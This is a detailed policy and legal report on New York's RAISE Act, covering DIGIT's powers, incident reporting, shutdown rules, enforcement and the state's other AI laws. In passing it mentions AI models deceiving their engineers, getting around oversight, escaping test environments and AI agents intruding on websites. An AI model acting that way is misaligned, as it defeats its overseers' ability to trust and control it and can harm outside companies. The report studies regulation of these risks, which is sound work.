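DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it does not need to go to court. It can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" on a company that pays late. The text is unclear about whether this collects the debt or doubles it.

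The daily fine adds up to only $365,000 over a year, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company that refused to register could face a larger penalty from the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. A disclosure statement appears to be such a document, and the Act allows the daily fine in addition to any other penalty. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that did not register.

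### Incident reports and confidentiality

DIGIT must provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee or a company whose systems an AI model had broken into could use it. DIGIT must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

Outsiders will often lack the facts to know whether an event meets the Act's narrow definition. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, local radio station WRFA's account of the governor's September announcement, describes the reporting channel as open to "suspected" incidents. That is sensible, because the channel is most useful when a developer has wrongly decided that it had nothing to report.

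The whole incident report, however old, is exempt from public records requests, not only the trade secrets in it. DIGIT must also ensure that only authorized staff can see developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. There is a good argument for this secrecy, since a report may describe a weakness the company has not yet repaired, and companies may write more candidly if competitors and the press will not read their reports.

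Nobody outside government can easily check how DIGIT responds to developers' reports. If a developer reported that its model had deceived its own engineers and the office did nothing, the public might learn of the deception only as one incident in a yearly total.

DIGIT decides whether to share reports and summaries with other government bodies. It can consider how severe an incident was, whether the danger continues and whether sharing would expose trade secrets. It must consider sending the reports and summaries to the attorney general, but it can decide not to.

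From January 1, 2028, the office must issue an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the law it recommends. The Act requires only that DIGIT send the report to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two technology committees, although WRFA called it a public report. Anonymity may be difficult with so few companies and such a narrow definition. If the office reviewed only one incident in a year, a well-informed reader could probably guess which company it involved.

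The office can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard in place of New York's, if it finds the federal standard at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this must tell DIGIT and send it a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal government. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also breaks New York's law. The office has no similar power to accept California's standard, so a company that reports an incident in California has to file again in New York.

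### What rules could DIGIT write?

The Act authorizes rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also allows the office to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office.

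Alston & Bird said DFS would be "setting standards for frontier AI model safety", which goes further than these words. The second sentence is about information, and "consider" is weaker than "adopt", although a court would probably read the two sentences together and let the office adopt what it had considered.

In September 2026, Hochul raised the possibility of an AI "kill switch". Edwards (2026) explained in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* that such switches would let either AI companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Requiring companies to be able to shut down their own models is quite different from letting the state order a shutdown. The table shows how the rulemaking section applies to both ideas and to some less drastic rules.

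| Possible rule | Could DIGIT adopt it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send DIGIT the full safety framework | Very likely | The section lists sending frameworks, and the Act's right to redact applies to documents a company publishes |
| Report stolen weights that have injured no one | Probably | It is an additional reporting requirement |
| Disclose whether and how quickly a model can be shut down | Probably | It is information about safety |
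| Build and maintain a way to shut down a model | Probably not | It is a duty to build something, not to report or publish |
| Shut down a model when the state orders it | Almost certainly not | Nothing in the Act authorizes such an order |

The rule on stolen weights would close one of the amended Act's worst gaps without a new law. A developer could object that lawmakers deliberately limited reportable thefts to those that cause death or injury. DIGIT could answer that the rule would create a separate report without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, which the second sentence seems to allow.

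A rule requiring a kill switch would be much harder to defend. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The council had broad authority over public health, but the court held that it had made a policy choice that belonged to the Legislature, which had repeatedly failed to agree on one. An AI company would point out that the Legislature had repealed a ban on dangerous deployments and replaced it with disclosure requirements. If DIGIT then wrote its own limits on operating a model, a court might well find that it had exceeded its authority.

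The office might have some indirect control over shutdown procedures. A framework must describe in detail how a company responds to critical safety incidents and handles models that get around oversight. DIGIT could require that description to include any shutdown procedure, and the company would have to follow the procedure once it was published. But a company without a shutdown procedure could comply by saying it had none.

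State officials and lawmakers have treated stronger controls as something that needs a new law. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described kill switches as a possible extension of the Act. At the end of October, Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment. The bill would expire with the legislative session at the end of 2026, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

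Even a clear legal power would have practical limits, because a company cannot turn off copies of a model that other people have downloaded or stolen. A federal bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system. A developer that had published a model's weights might be unable to comply.

### How the state has set up the office

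The December agreement provided for an office but did not name it. Hochul proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". She wanted it to coordinate policy on social media, chatbots and pricing algorithms as well as frontier models. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) noted that she gave no details of its structure or authority. By July, the plan was for DIGIT to start with the RAISE Act, according to the New York Governor's Office's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

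The wider mission could help the office attract staff who work on several kinds of technology, but it could also distract them. The Act lets DFS charge frontier developers only for the cost of administering it, so the state will need to fund the rest of DIGIT's work another way.

On September 21, a little over three months before the law was to take effect, the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His experience suits an office that will spend much of its time checking filings, but it does not include building or testing frontier models.

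WRFA reported that when Gilman started, DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, with help from the state's information technology and homeland security agencies. More full-time staff were to join in the following weeks and months. Finance.ua reported that the state had not decided how large the office would eventually be.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. According to National Law Review, a developer sets up an account, confirms that the person using it has authority to act for the company, and submits the disclosure statement. Under DFS guidance on reporting deadlines, the summary of internal-use risk for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30.

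Guidance shows companies how the office interprets the law, but it lacks the force of a regulation. There was no sign of draft regulations by December 4, 2026. State law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days, so unless DIGIT uses the emergency procedure, the Act will take effect without any rules made under it.

It is also unclear which companies have registered. The Paypers and Infobae reported the portal's launch but named no registrants. DIGIT's public list should eventually identify them, and will also show which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

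### The research center at Binghamton University

On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the research center she had proposed in January for SUNY Binghamton, saying, "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will test AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks.

A $30 million gift and $25 million in capital from SUNY fund the center. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, led the donors, according to *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* from the New York Governor's Office. He also chairs the board of Empire AI, whose supercomputer the center will use.

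Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that the center's interim directors are two computer scientists, Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. The center will bring together about 80 experts from around the state. They may not all be full-time employees, since professors who contribute to such centers usually keep their university jobs.

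The researchers will study whether people can manipulate AI systems, and whether the systems produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. In CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, Morrisett said one hard problem was using "formal methods" to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a program will always behave in a specified way. Nobody can yet prove much about what a large AI model will do, but researchers may be able to prove that the much simpler software around it will not open a connection to the internet.

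The review of frameworks could make up for some of DIGIT's lack of technical staff. A lawyer can check whether a framework covers all ten required subjects, but it takes a scientist to judge whether the company's test would detect dangerous biological knowledge. If the center published such judgments, customers and lawmakers could compare companies without relying only on the companies' own descriptions.

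But the Act does not mention the center and gives it no right to a company's models or test records. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. It can buy access to a released chatbot or download an open model, but it cannot get access to an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates. DIGIT might be able to share confidential summaries with Binghamton because Binghamton is a public university. It is much less certain that DIGIT could also share them with researchers employed by Cornell or Columbia.

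The center also has no power to enforce its conclusions. If its researchers found a company's framework weak, the company could leave it unchanged as long as the framework met the Act's requirements and the company followed it.

### The attorney general and the ASSET unit

DIGIT receives the documents and can levy the daily fine, but only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The governor appoints the head of DFS, while New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately, so the two offices could disagree about how aggressively to enforce the law.

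On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency, or ASSET, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that ASSET belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with its internet and technology bureau. The unit will also draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

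ASSET appears to be the first state enforcement team that works only on AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The attorney general was still recruiting lawyers for it in late November, so, like DIGIT, it may begin 2027 only partly staffed.

James can act without a referral from DIGIT. In September, her office asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* described. The portal does not add to the protection against being fired that New York's Labor Law already provides.

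The attorney general can also use laws that cover much more than frontier models, including New York's data security law and the federal law against hacking. These laws could matter after an event like the July attack on Hugging Face, which apparently fell outside the reporting rules. The Legal 500 reported that a few states had filed or were considering cases, generally under consumer protection laws, over AI agents that intruded on other companies' websites. New York could try the same approach, though a company might answer that nobody there intended the intrusion.

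### Can the state check what companies report?

The most serious doubt about DIGIT is whether it can tell when a company is wrong. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supported the original bill, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up at some risk to their careers. He said that even the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to information and only a few days to work.

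Mandatory reports will be better than voluntary ones, and a company that lies in them risks a penalty. But an honest company can be wrong about its own model. DIGIT could read in a summary that the company found little risk, and be unable to repeat the tests behind that finding.

Snyder favors the provision in the RAISE Act 2.0 that would require companies to hire independent, state-licensed examiners. Examiners with the same technical background as a company's researchers could question the researchers' claims. This would go further than the audit requirement that the sponsors removed in June 2025, because the state would decide who was qualified. But licensing would take time, and the people best able to examine frontier models often work for the companies that make them.

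The state can reasonably argue that the office has enough capacity, since it has to supervise perhaps ten companies and DFS can charge them for its costs. If $10.4 million proves too little, the Legislature can approve a larger budget without using general tax revenue. Hiring experienced researchers may be harder, because AI companies pay them far more than a state agency can.

*New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the state having a separate system, arguing that a second regime for the same risks would produce "more friction, not more coherence". The objection has some force for registration, fees and duplicate incident reports, but less for safety frameworks, where the two states' requirements nearly match.

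States could reduce the cost of having separate systems by sharing information. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He was particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. If DIGIT received a summary of such a model, it might be more useful to the state where the company has its laboratory than to New York.

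The amended Act already gives DIGIT the discretion to do this. Keeping a report confidential after it leaves New York would be harder. The Act's exemption from public records requests does not apply in other states, so DIGIT would need to know that the recipient's laws, or an agreement with the recipient, would protect the report. In California, incident reports also go to an emergency-services office, which may not have access to a platform built for financial regulators.

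## What other AI laws did New York enact in 2024 and 2025?

The table below lists eight of the other laws on artificial intelligence or automated systems that New York enacted in 2024 and 2025. All eight regulate what people do with a system, such as setting a price, making an advertisement or offering a chatbot as a companion, regardless of how much computing went into training a model.

Three of the eight laws were part of the state budget, which the governor proposes and negotiates with legislative leaders before the legislature votes on it. The other five were separate bills.

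| Law | Main duty | Penalty or remedy | Effective date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive political media | Label manipulated images, video and audio | Court order and legal costs, in a suit by the candidate depicted | April 2024 | Budget |
| Contracts for digital replicas | Describe the replica's uses specifically, or negotiate with the performer's lawyer or union | The clause is unenforceable | January 1, 2025 | Separate bill |
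| LOADinG Act | State agencies disclose automated tools they use in employment decisions | No fine | 2025 | Separate bill, then a chapter amendment |
| Personalized pricing | Tell shoppers that an algorithm used their data | Up to $1,000 per violation, after a warning | July 2025, but not enforced until November | Budget |
| AI companions | Respond to signs of suicide risk and remind users that they are not talking to a person | Up to $15,000 a day | November 5, 2025 | Budget |
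| Replicas of dead performers | Get consent from whoever holds the performer's rights | $2,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus profits | December 11, 2025 | Separate bill |
| Rent-setting software | Do not set rents on the advice of software that coordinates landlords | State antitrust penalties | December 15, 2025; partly blocked since September 2026 | Separate bill |
| Synthetic performers in advertising | Disclose that a performer is computer-generated | $1,000, then $5,000 | June 9, 2026 | Separate bill |

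### State agencies, elections and performers

The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) went through much the same bargaining as the RAISE Act, a year earlier. The text Hochul signed in December 2024 barred agencies from using automated systems without meaningful human review to decide on public benefits or on matters that materially affected people's rights or safety. It also required agencies to test the systems regularly for accuracy and bias. A chapter amendment in February 2025 replaced those rules with narrower ones. Agencies must now publish a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems. The amended law also protects public employees from losing their jobs to AI, but it offers much less protection to people denied benefits by an automated system.

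The election law covers realistic but false depictions of what someone said or did. Anyone who knowingly distributes one in a political message must state that it "has been manipulated", with exceptions for satire and news reporting. A campaign can broadcast a fake recording of its opponent if it includes the label.

Three laws protect performers. One covers contract clauses that let a studio scan an actor and use the digital copy in scenes the actor would otherwise have played. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated it for the actor. A clause permitting "any use in any medium" could therefore be enforceable if the actor's lawyer negotiated it.

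Hochul signed the other two on December 11, 2025, eight days before the RAISE Act. One requires advertisers to disclose when an ad uses computer-generated performers who look human but do not resemble any identifiable person. The other strengthens an existing law on digital copies of dead performers. Producers could previously avoid liability by adding a disclaimer that the copy was unauthorized, but they now need consent from the performer's heirs or other rights holders.

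### AI companions

The AI companion law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, covers chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship. A system meets the definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) only if it remembers earlier conversations to personalize later ones, asks emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters.

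An app that plays a boyfriend, remembers a user's bad week and opens the next conversation by asking how she feels would clearly qualify. A general assistant might not, even if it remembers her and talks about her week whenever she brings it up. That could depend on whether a follow-up question such as "How are you coping?" goes beyond a direct response. The law also excludes customer service, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. People confide in general assistants too, so some users at risk of suicide may be talking to a chatbot the law does not cover.

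*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law, 2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include referring the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. An operator that misses a warning sign has not necessarily broken the law, since its efforts may still have been reasonable.

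The second duty is to remind users that they are not communicating with a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the reminder at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who talked to a companion from 8 p.m. until 3 a.m. would see it at 8, 11 and 2.

Bores, who supported the law, explained the purpose of the reminder in WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said people know that a companion is an AI but begin to treat it as a person, and that an interruption can slow their emotional attachment. If users already know they are talking to an AI, the reminder's value depends on whether a brief interruption every three hours changes how they feel. The crisis referral is easier to justify because it directs people in danger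 to help.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025) lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The state can sue an operator that is only "about to" break the law and does not have to send a warning first. A company that ran an AI companion without a protocol for 67 days could owe just over $1 million, more than the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation.

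Hochul had championed the law in her budget proposal. When it took effect, she sent companies an open letter about their duties, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. In the same announcement, Kristen Gonzalez said companies were already changing their policies to protect children, but she did not name any. The 2025 budget also made it a crime to use AI to generate sexual content from a minor's image, WSKG reported.

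According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the governor signed a stricter law for users under 18 in October 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires operators to check ages, and prohibits features such as flattery and claims to be human.

### Prices based on personal data

New York lets an online shop use what it knows about customers to charge two people different prices for the same shoes, but the shop must display this notice beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

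The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) requires the notice for prices that fluctuate with conditions and that an algorithm sets using data linked to a particular consumer or device. An airline would need the notice if it raised a fare for one traveler because she had searched for the route five times, but not if it raised the fare for everyone as seats sold. The algorithm does not have to be AI, since the definition covers any automated process that follows a set of rules.

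The law exempts insurers, many financial companies and discounts for existing subscribers. A taxi or ride-hailing company may also use a passenger's location without giving the notice, if it does so only to calculate a fare from distance and time.

The notice doesn't reveal which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down. A grocery shopper who gets 10% off coffee because she often buys it sees the same notice as one who pays 10% more because of her address. Either shopper would have to compare her price with another customer's to learn whether it is a good one.

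Before going to court, the attorney general must send the seller a letter describing the violation and allowing time to comply. Only a seller that continues the violation can face a court order and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The total could still be large for a big retailer if a court counted every unlabeled price as a separate violation.

Hochul signed the pricing law on May 9, 2025 as part of the budget, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*. Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) gives its effective date as November 10. The law's formal start date was in July, but a lawsuit delayed enforcement.

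### The retailers' lawsuit

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued the attorney general in the summer of 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argued that retailers used customers' data to save customers money and that the state was making retailers attach a "misleading and ominous warning" to their prices.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can generally require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if it reasonably serves a public interest and is not too burdensome.

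Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on October 8, 2025. He wrote that the notice is "necessarily accurate" because the duty applies only when a seller has set a price in the way the notice describes, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The retailers replied that a literally true statement can still mislead. Wang reported in *NY Wins Right to Enforce Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Rules* that Rakoff also found the notice did not make the retailers take sides in a political controversy, and said they remained free to express their own views of algorithmic pricing.

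His reasoning on accuracy is strong. The retailers' better argument is that capital letters beside a discount may make shoppers suspect a higher price, but a shop can address that by adding "You saved $4."

The dismissal ended the pause in enforcement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. The National Retail Federation appealed later that month, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025). In its *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026), the federation argued that the notice was controversial, not purely factual, and unrelated to preventing deception. The state responded in February with the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026). There was no sign of a ruling by December 4, 2026.

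In June 2026, New York lawmakers passed a bill to ban most personalized pricing, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones. Grocery stores, business groups and delivery services lobbied hard against it, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). The bill protects loyalty programs that customers choose to join, but a grocers' association said its members would end their programs because the wording was unclear.

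### Rent-setting software

New York became the first state to prohibit algorithmic tools in setting residential rents, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). These tools, from companies such as RealPage, analyze rental data and recommend what landlords should charge. If competing landlords all follow the same software, they may be able to raise rents together without speaking to one another.

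The law, S7882, added a section to the Donnelly Act, the state's antitrust statute. One subsection prohibits helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing software for that purpose. Another prohibits a landlord from knowingly or recklessly setting rents or other lease terms on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reports that Hochul signed the law on October 16, 2025, while Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) gives October 15.

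RealPage sued in November, before the law took effect. It argued that the state was banning advice, according to the case history in Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*. The attorney general answered that pricing algorithms could let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow.

On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the subsection on landlords. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, so the state had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal of protecting consumers. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), the subsection probably failed that test because it did not distinguish public from private data. The ban covered both programs that studied public apartment listings and programs that pooled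 competitors' confidential leases, although confidential data makes collusion much easier.

The ruling was narrow, and the judge called it a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*, 2026). The rule against helping landlords collude remains in force, and the order does not prevent private lawsuits. The attorney general asked the judge to reconsider on October 14. Two weeks later, RealPage was urging her to keep the order (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026). Lawmakers could fix much of the defect by limiting the ban to software that uses private data.

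### Rules on uses and rules on developers

Unlike the RAISE Act, which applies to those who train frontier models and concerns potential disasters, these eight laws apply to those who use AI systems in particular ways. Most protect people who deal with those systems, such as shoppers, tenants and teenagers.

That difference largely explains who fought each law. Retailers sued over the pricing notice because they would have to display it, and RealPage sued over the rent law because it sells the software. Developers of large models had little reason to spend money on either case. The RAISE Act imposed duties on those developers, so they, their investors and their trade groups led the opposition.

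This difference also explains some of the arguments over the RAISE Act. A law on one use of AI can prescribe the exact sentence companies must say, and opponents then object to having to say it. The RAISE Act as passed required companies to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, so its opponents complained that they could not know what the law required. Supporters of a law on one use can usually point to people the practice has already harmed, while supporters of the RAISE Act had to rely on tests and forecasts, which made it easier for the industry to say there was no urgency.

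But rules on uses do not always meet less resistance from AI companies. In 2026 the Legislature almost unanimously passed a bill requiring every generative AI system to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". Gonzalez and Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several lawmakers, including them. The notice would have cost companies little, and ChatGPT already displayed one like it. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta still lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul on it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hochul vetoed it on November 20.

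She objected that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and could violate the First Amendment by requiring warnings on creative work that nobody expects to be factual. For example, a screenwriter who asks a chatbot for a dragon scene does not need a warning that it may be inaccurate. The bill's broad scope also gave film companies a reason to lobby on it, whereas the companion law had avoided many potential opponents by excluding most business software.

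The RAISE Act would have covered perhaps ten companies, so the number of companies affected cannot alone explain the opposition to it. Like the accuracy bill, it regulated the main products of the largest AI developers. Both bills also came from legislators and then awaited the governor's decision for months, which gave opponents time to seek a veto. The companion law also covered some AI companies' products, but Hochul had proposed it herself, so persuading her to reject it would have been much harder.

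Bans also met more resistance than disclosure rules. New York's pricing notice survived its first court challenge, but a judge blocked part of the rent ban. When lawmakers tried to replace the pricing notice with a ban, grocers warned that they would end their loyalty programs. Technology groups preferred California's disclosure rules to the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous deployments.

A disclosure law can still be challenged. Rakoff upheld a requirement to display one fixed sentence about something a retailer had already done. The amended RAISE Act requires a company to explain in detail how it handles catastrophic risks, which involves much more judgment, so a developer that sued could argue that the pricing decision doesn't apply.

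## Can the federal government stop New York from enforcing the Act?

Congress can stop New York from enforcing the RAISE Act by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, it. A federal court can also block the Act if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The president cannot block it alone, but President Trump has told federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not acted, and there was no sign that the Justice Department or any company had sued New York over the Act.

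### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the U.S. House passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, while that bill was before the Senate. If the House text had become law, New York could not have enforced the Act until 2035.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. To keep the moratorium in the bill, they made it a condition of federal broadband funding. A late attempt to shorten it to five years failed. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

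In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Trump then turned to the agencies he controls, signing Executive Order 14365 while Hochul and lawmakers were still negotiating over the RAISE Act. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that state laws create 50 different sets of rules, push developers to build ideological bias into models, and sometimes regulate business beyond a state's borders.

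The table lists the tasks he assigned. Their status comes mainly from Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Who | Task | Deadline | Status by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
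| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Overdue in April; no later sign of it |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Overdue in April; no later sign of it |
| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on other grants | None | No known result |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Draft opened for comment on July 1 |
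| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start a proceeding on a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Not yet due, if there is no list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Published on March 20 |

The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, but Trump told Commerce to list at least two kinds of law. The first kind requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", which the RAISE Act does not do. The second makes developers disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The RAISE Act is mostly a disclosure law, so an administration that wanted to list it would probably use the second category. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named it among the laws that Commerce might list.

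The broadband condition applies to money left over after states have paid to build networks, about $21 billion nationally by Mondaq's estimate. New York's entire allocation from the program was about $665 million, so the state could lose only part of that. For other grants, Trump suggested that a state could keep its AI law if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

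He also listed exceptions for child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, with room to add others. These exceptions limit only what his advisers could recommend to Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, for example. The RAISE Act fits none of the three named exceptions.

### What an order can do to a state law

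An executive order is an instruction to the president's administration. It can direct government lawyers to go to court or an agency to start a proceeding, but it cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. The Constitution gives priority over state law to federal laws, treaties and the Constitution itself.

The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum instructing state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling by reconsidering the cases of certain Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, because Congress had not made the ruling enforceable. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court said that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not override state law. Trump's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation is a priority of this kind unless Congress enacts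 it.

Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compared the order with the deregulation of airlines, when Congress prohibited states from regulating fares and routes. The task force seeks similar uniformity without such a statute, so it has to persuade a court that each state law it challenges is invalid under existing law.

The president also has limited power over grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. A president has less power to set conditions, because Congress decides the terms of federal spending. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made this objection to the broadband condition in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). Laying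 internet cables is also much less related to publishing a plan for catastrophic AI risk than highways are to drunk driving.

### Hochul's decision to sign

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. She signed that day partly because her ten days to act on the bill were ending, but she could have vetoed it or asked lawmakers to wait for Congress.

In announcing her decision, Hochul said the federal government was lagging behind and had failed to adopt sensible rules to protect the public. She also cited the "unified benchmark" with California, which partly addressed Trump's complaint about 50 different sets of rules but not his demand that Washington set the common rules.

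### The administration's actions in 2026

Commerce has apparently not published its list, so it has not formally named the RAISE Act. Proskauer's undated post *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* also found neither the list nor the broadband notice. The delay also affects the FCC, whose deadline runs from the list's publication.

In its best-known case, the Justice Department sued Colorado over the state's discrimination law, as did Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have helped persuade Colorado to weaken its law, but they set no precedent against other states. New York would be less likely to weaken its own law, since the RAISE Act's sponsors are already proposing stricter rules.

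The White House has shown what it thinks of such laws most clearly in Utah. In February, it sent state lawmakers a memo opposing HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The memo, which Roll Call obtained, called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal argument. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later withdrew it. The White House would presumably object to New York's law for similar reasons, but it has much less influence over Democrats in Albany than over Republicans in Utah.

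Federal pressure has not stopped states from legislating. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, against 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thought federal pressure may have contributed to that fall, but found no simple relation between the fall and a state's governing party or the broadband money it stood to receive.

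### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no relevant law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause, and it is one of the grounds on which Trump told the task force to sue.

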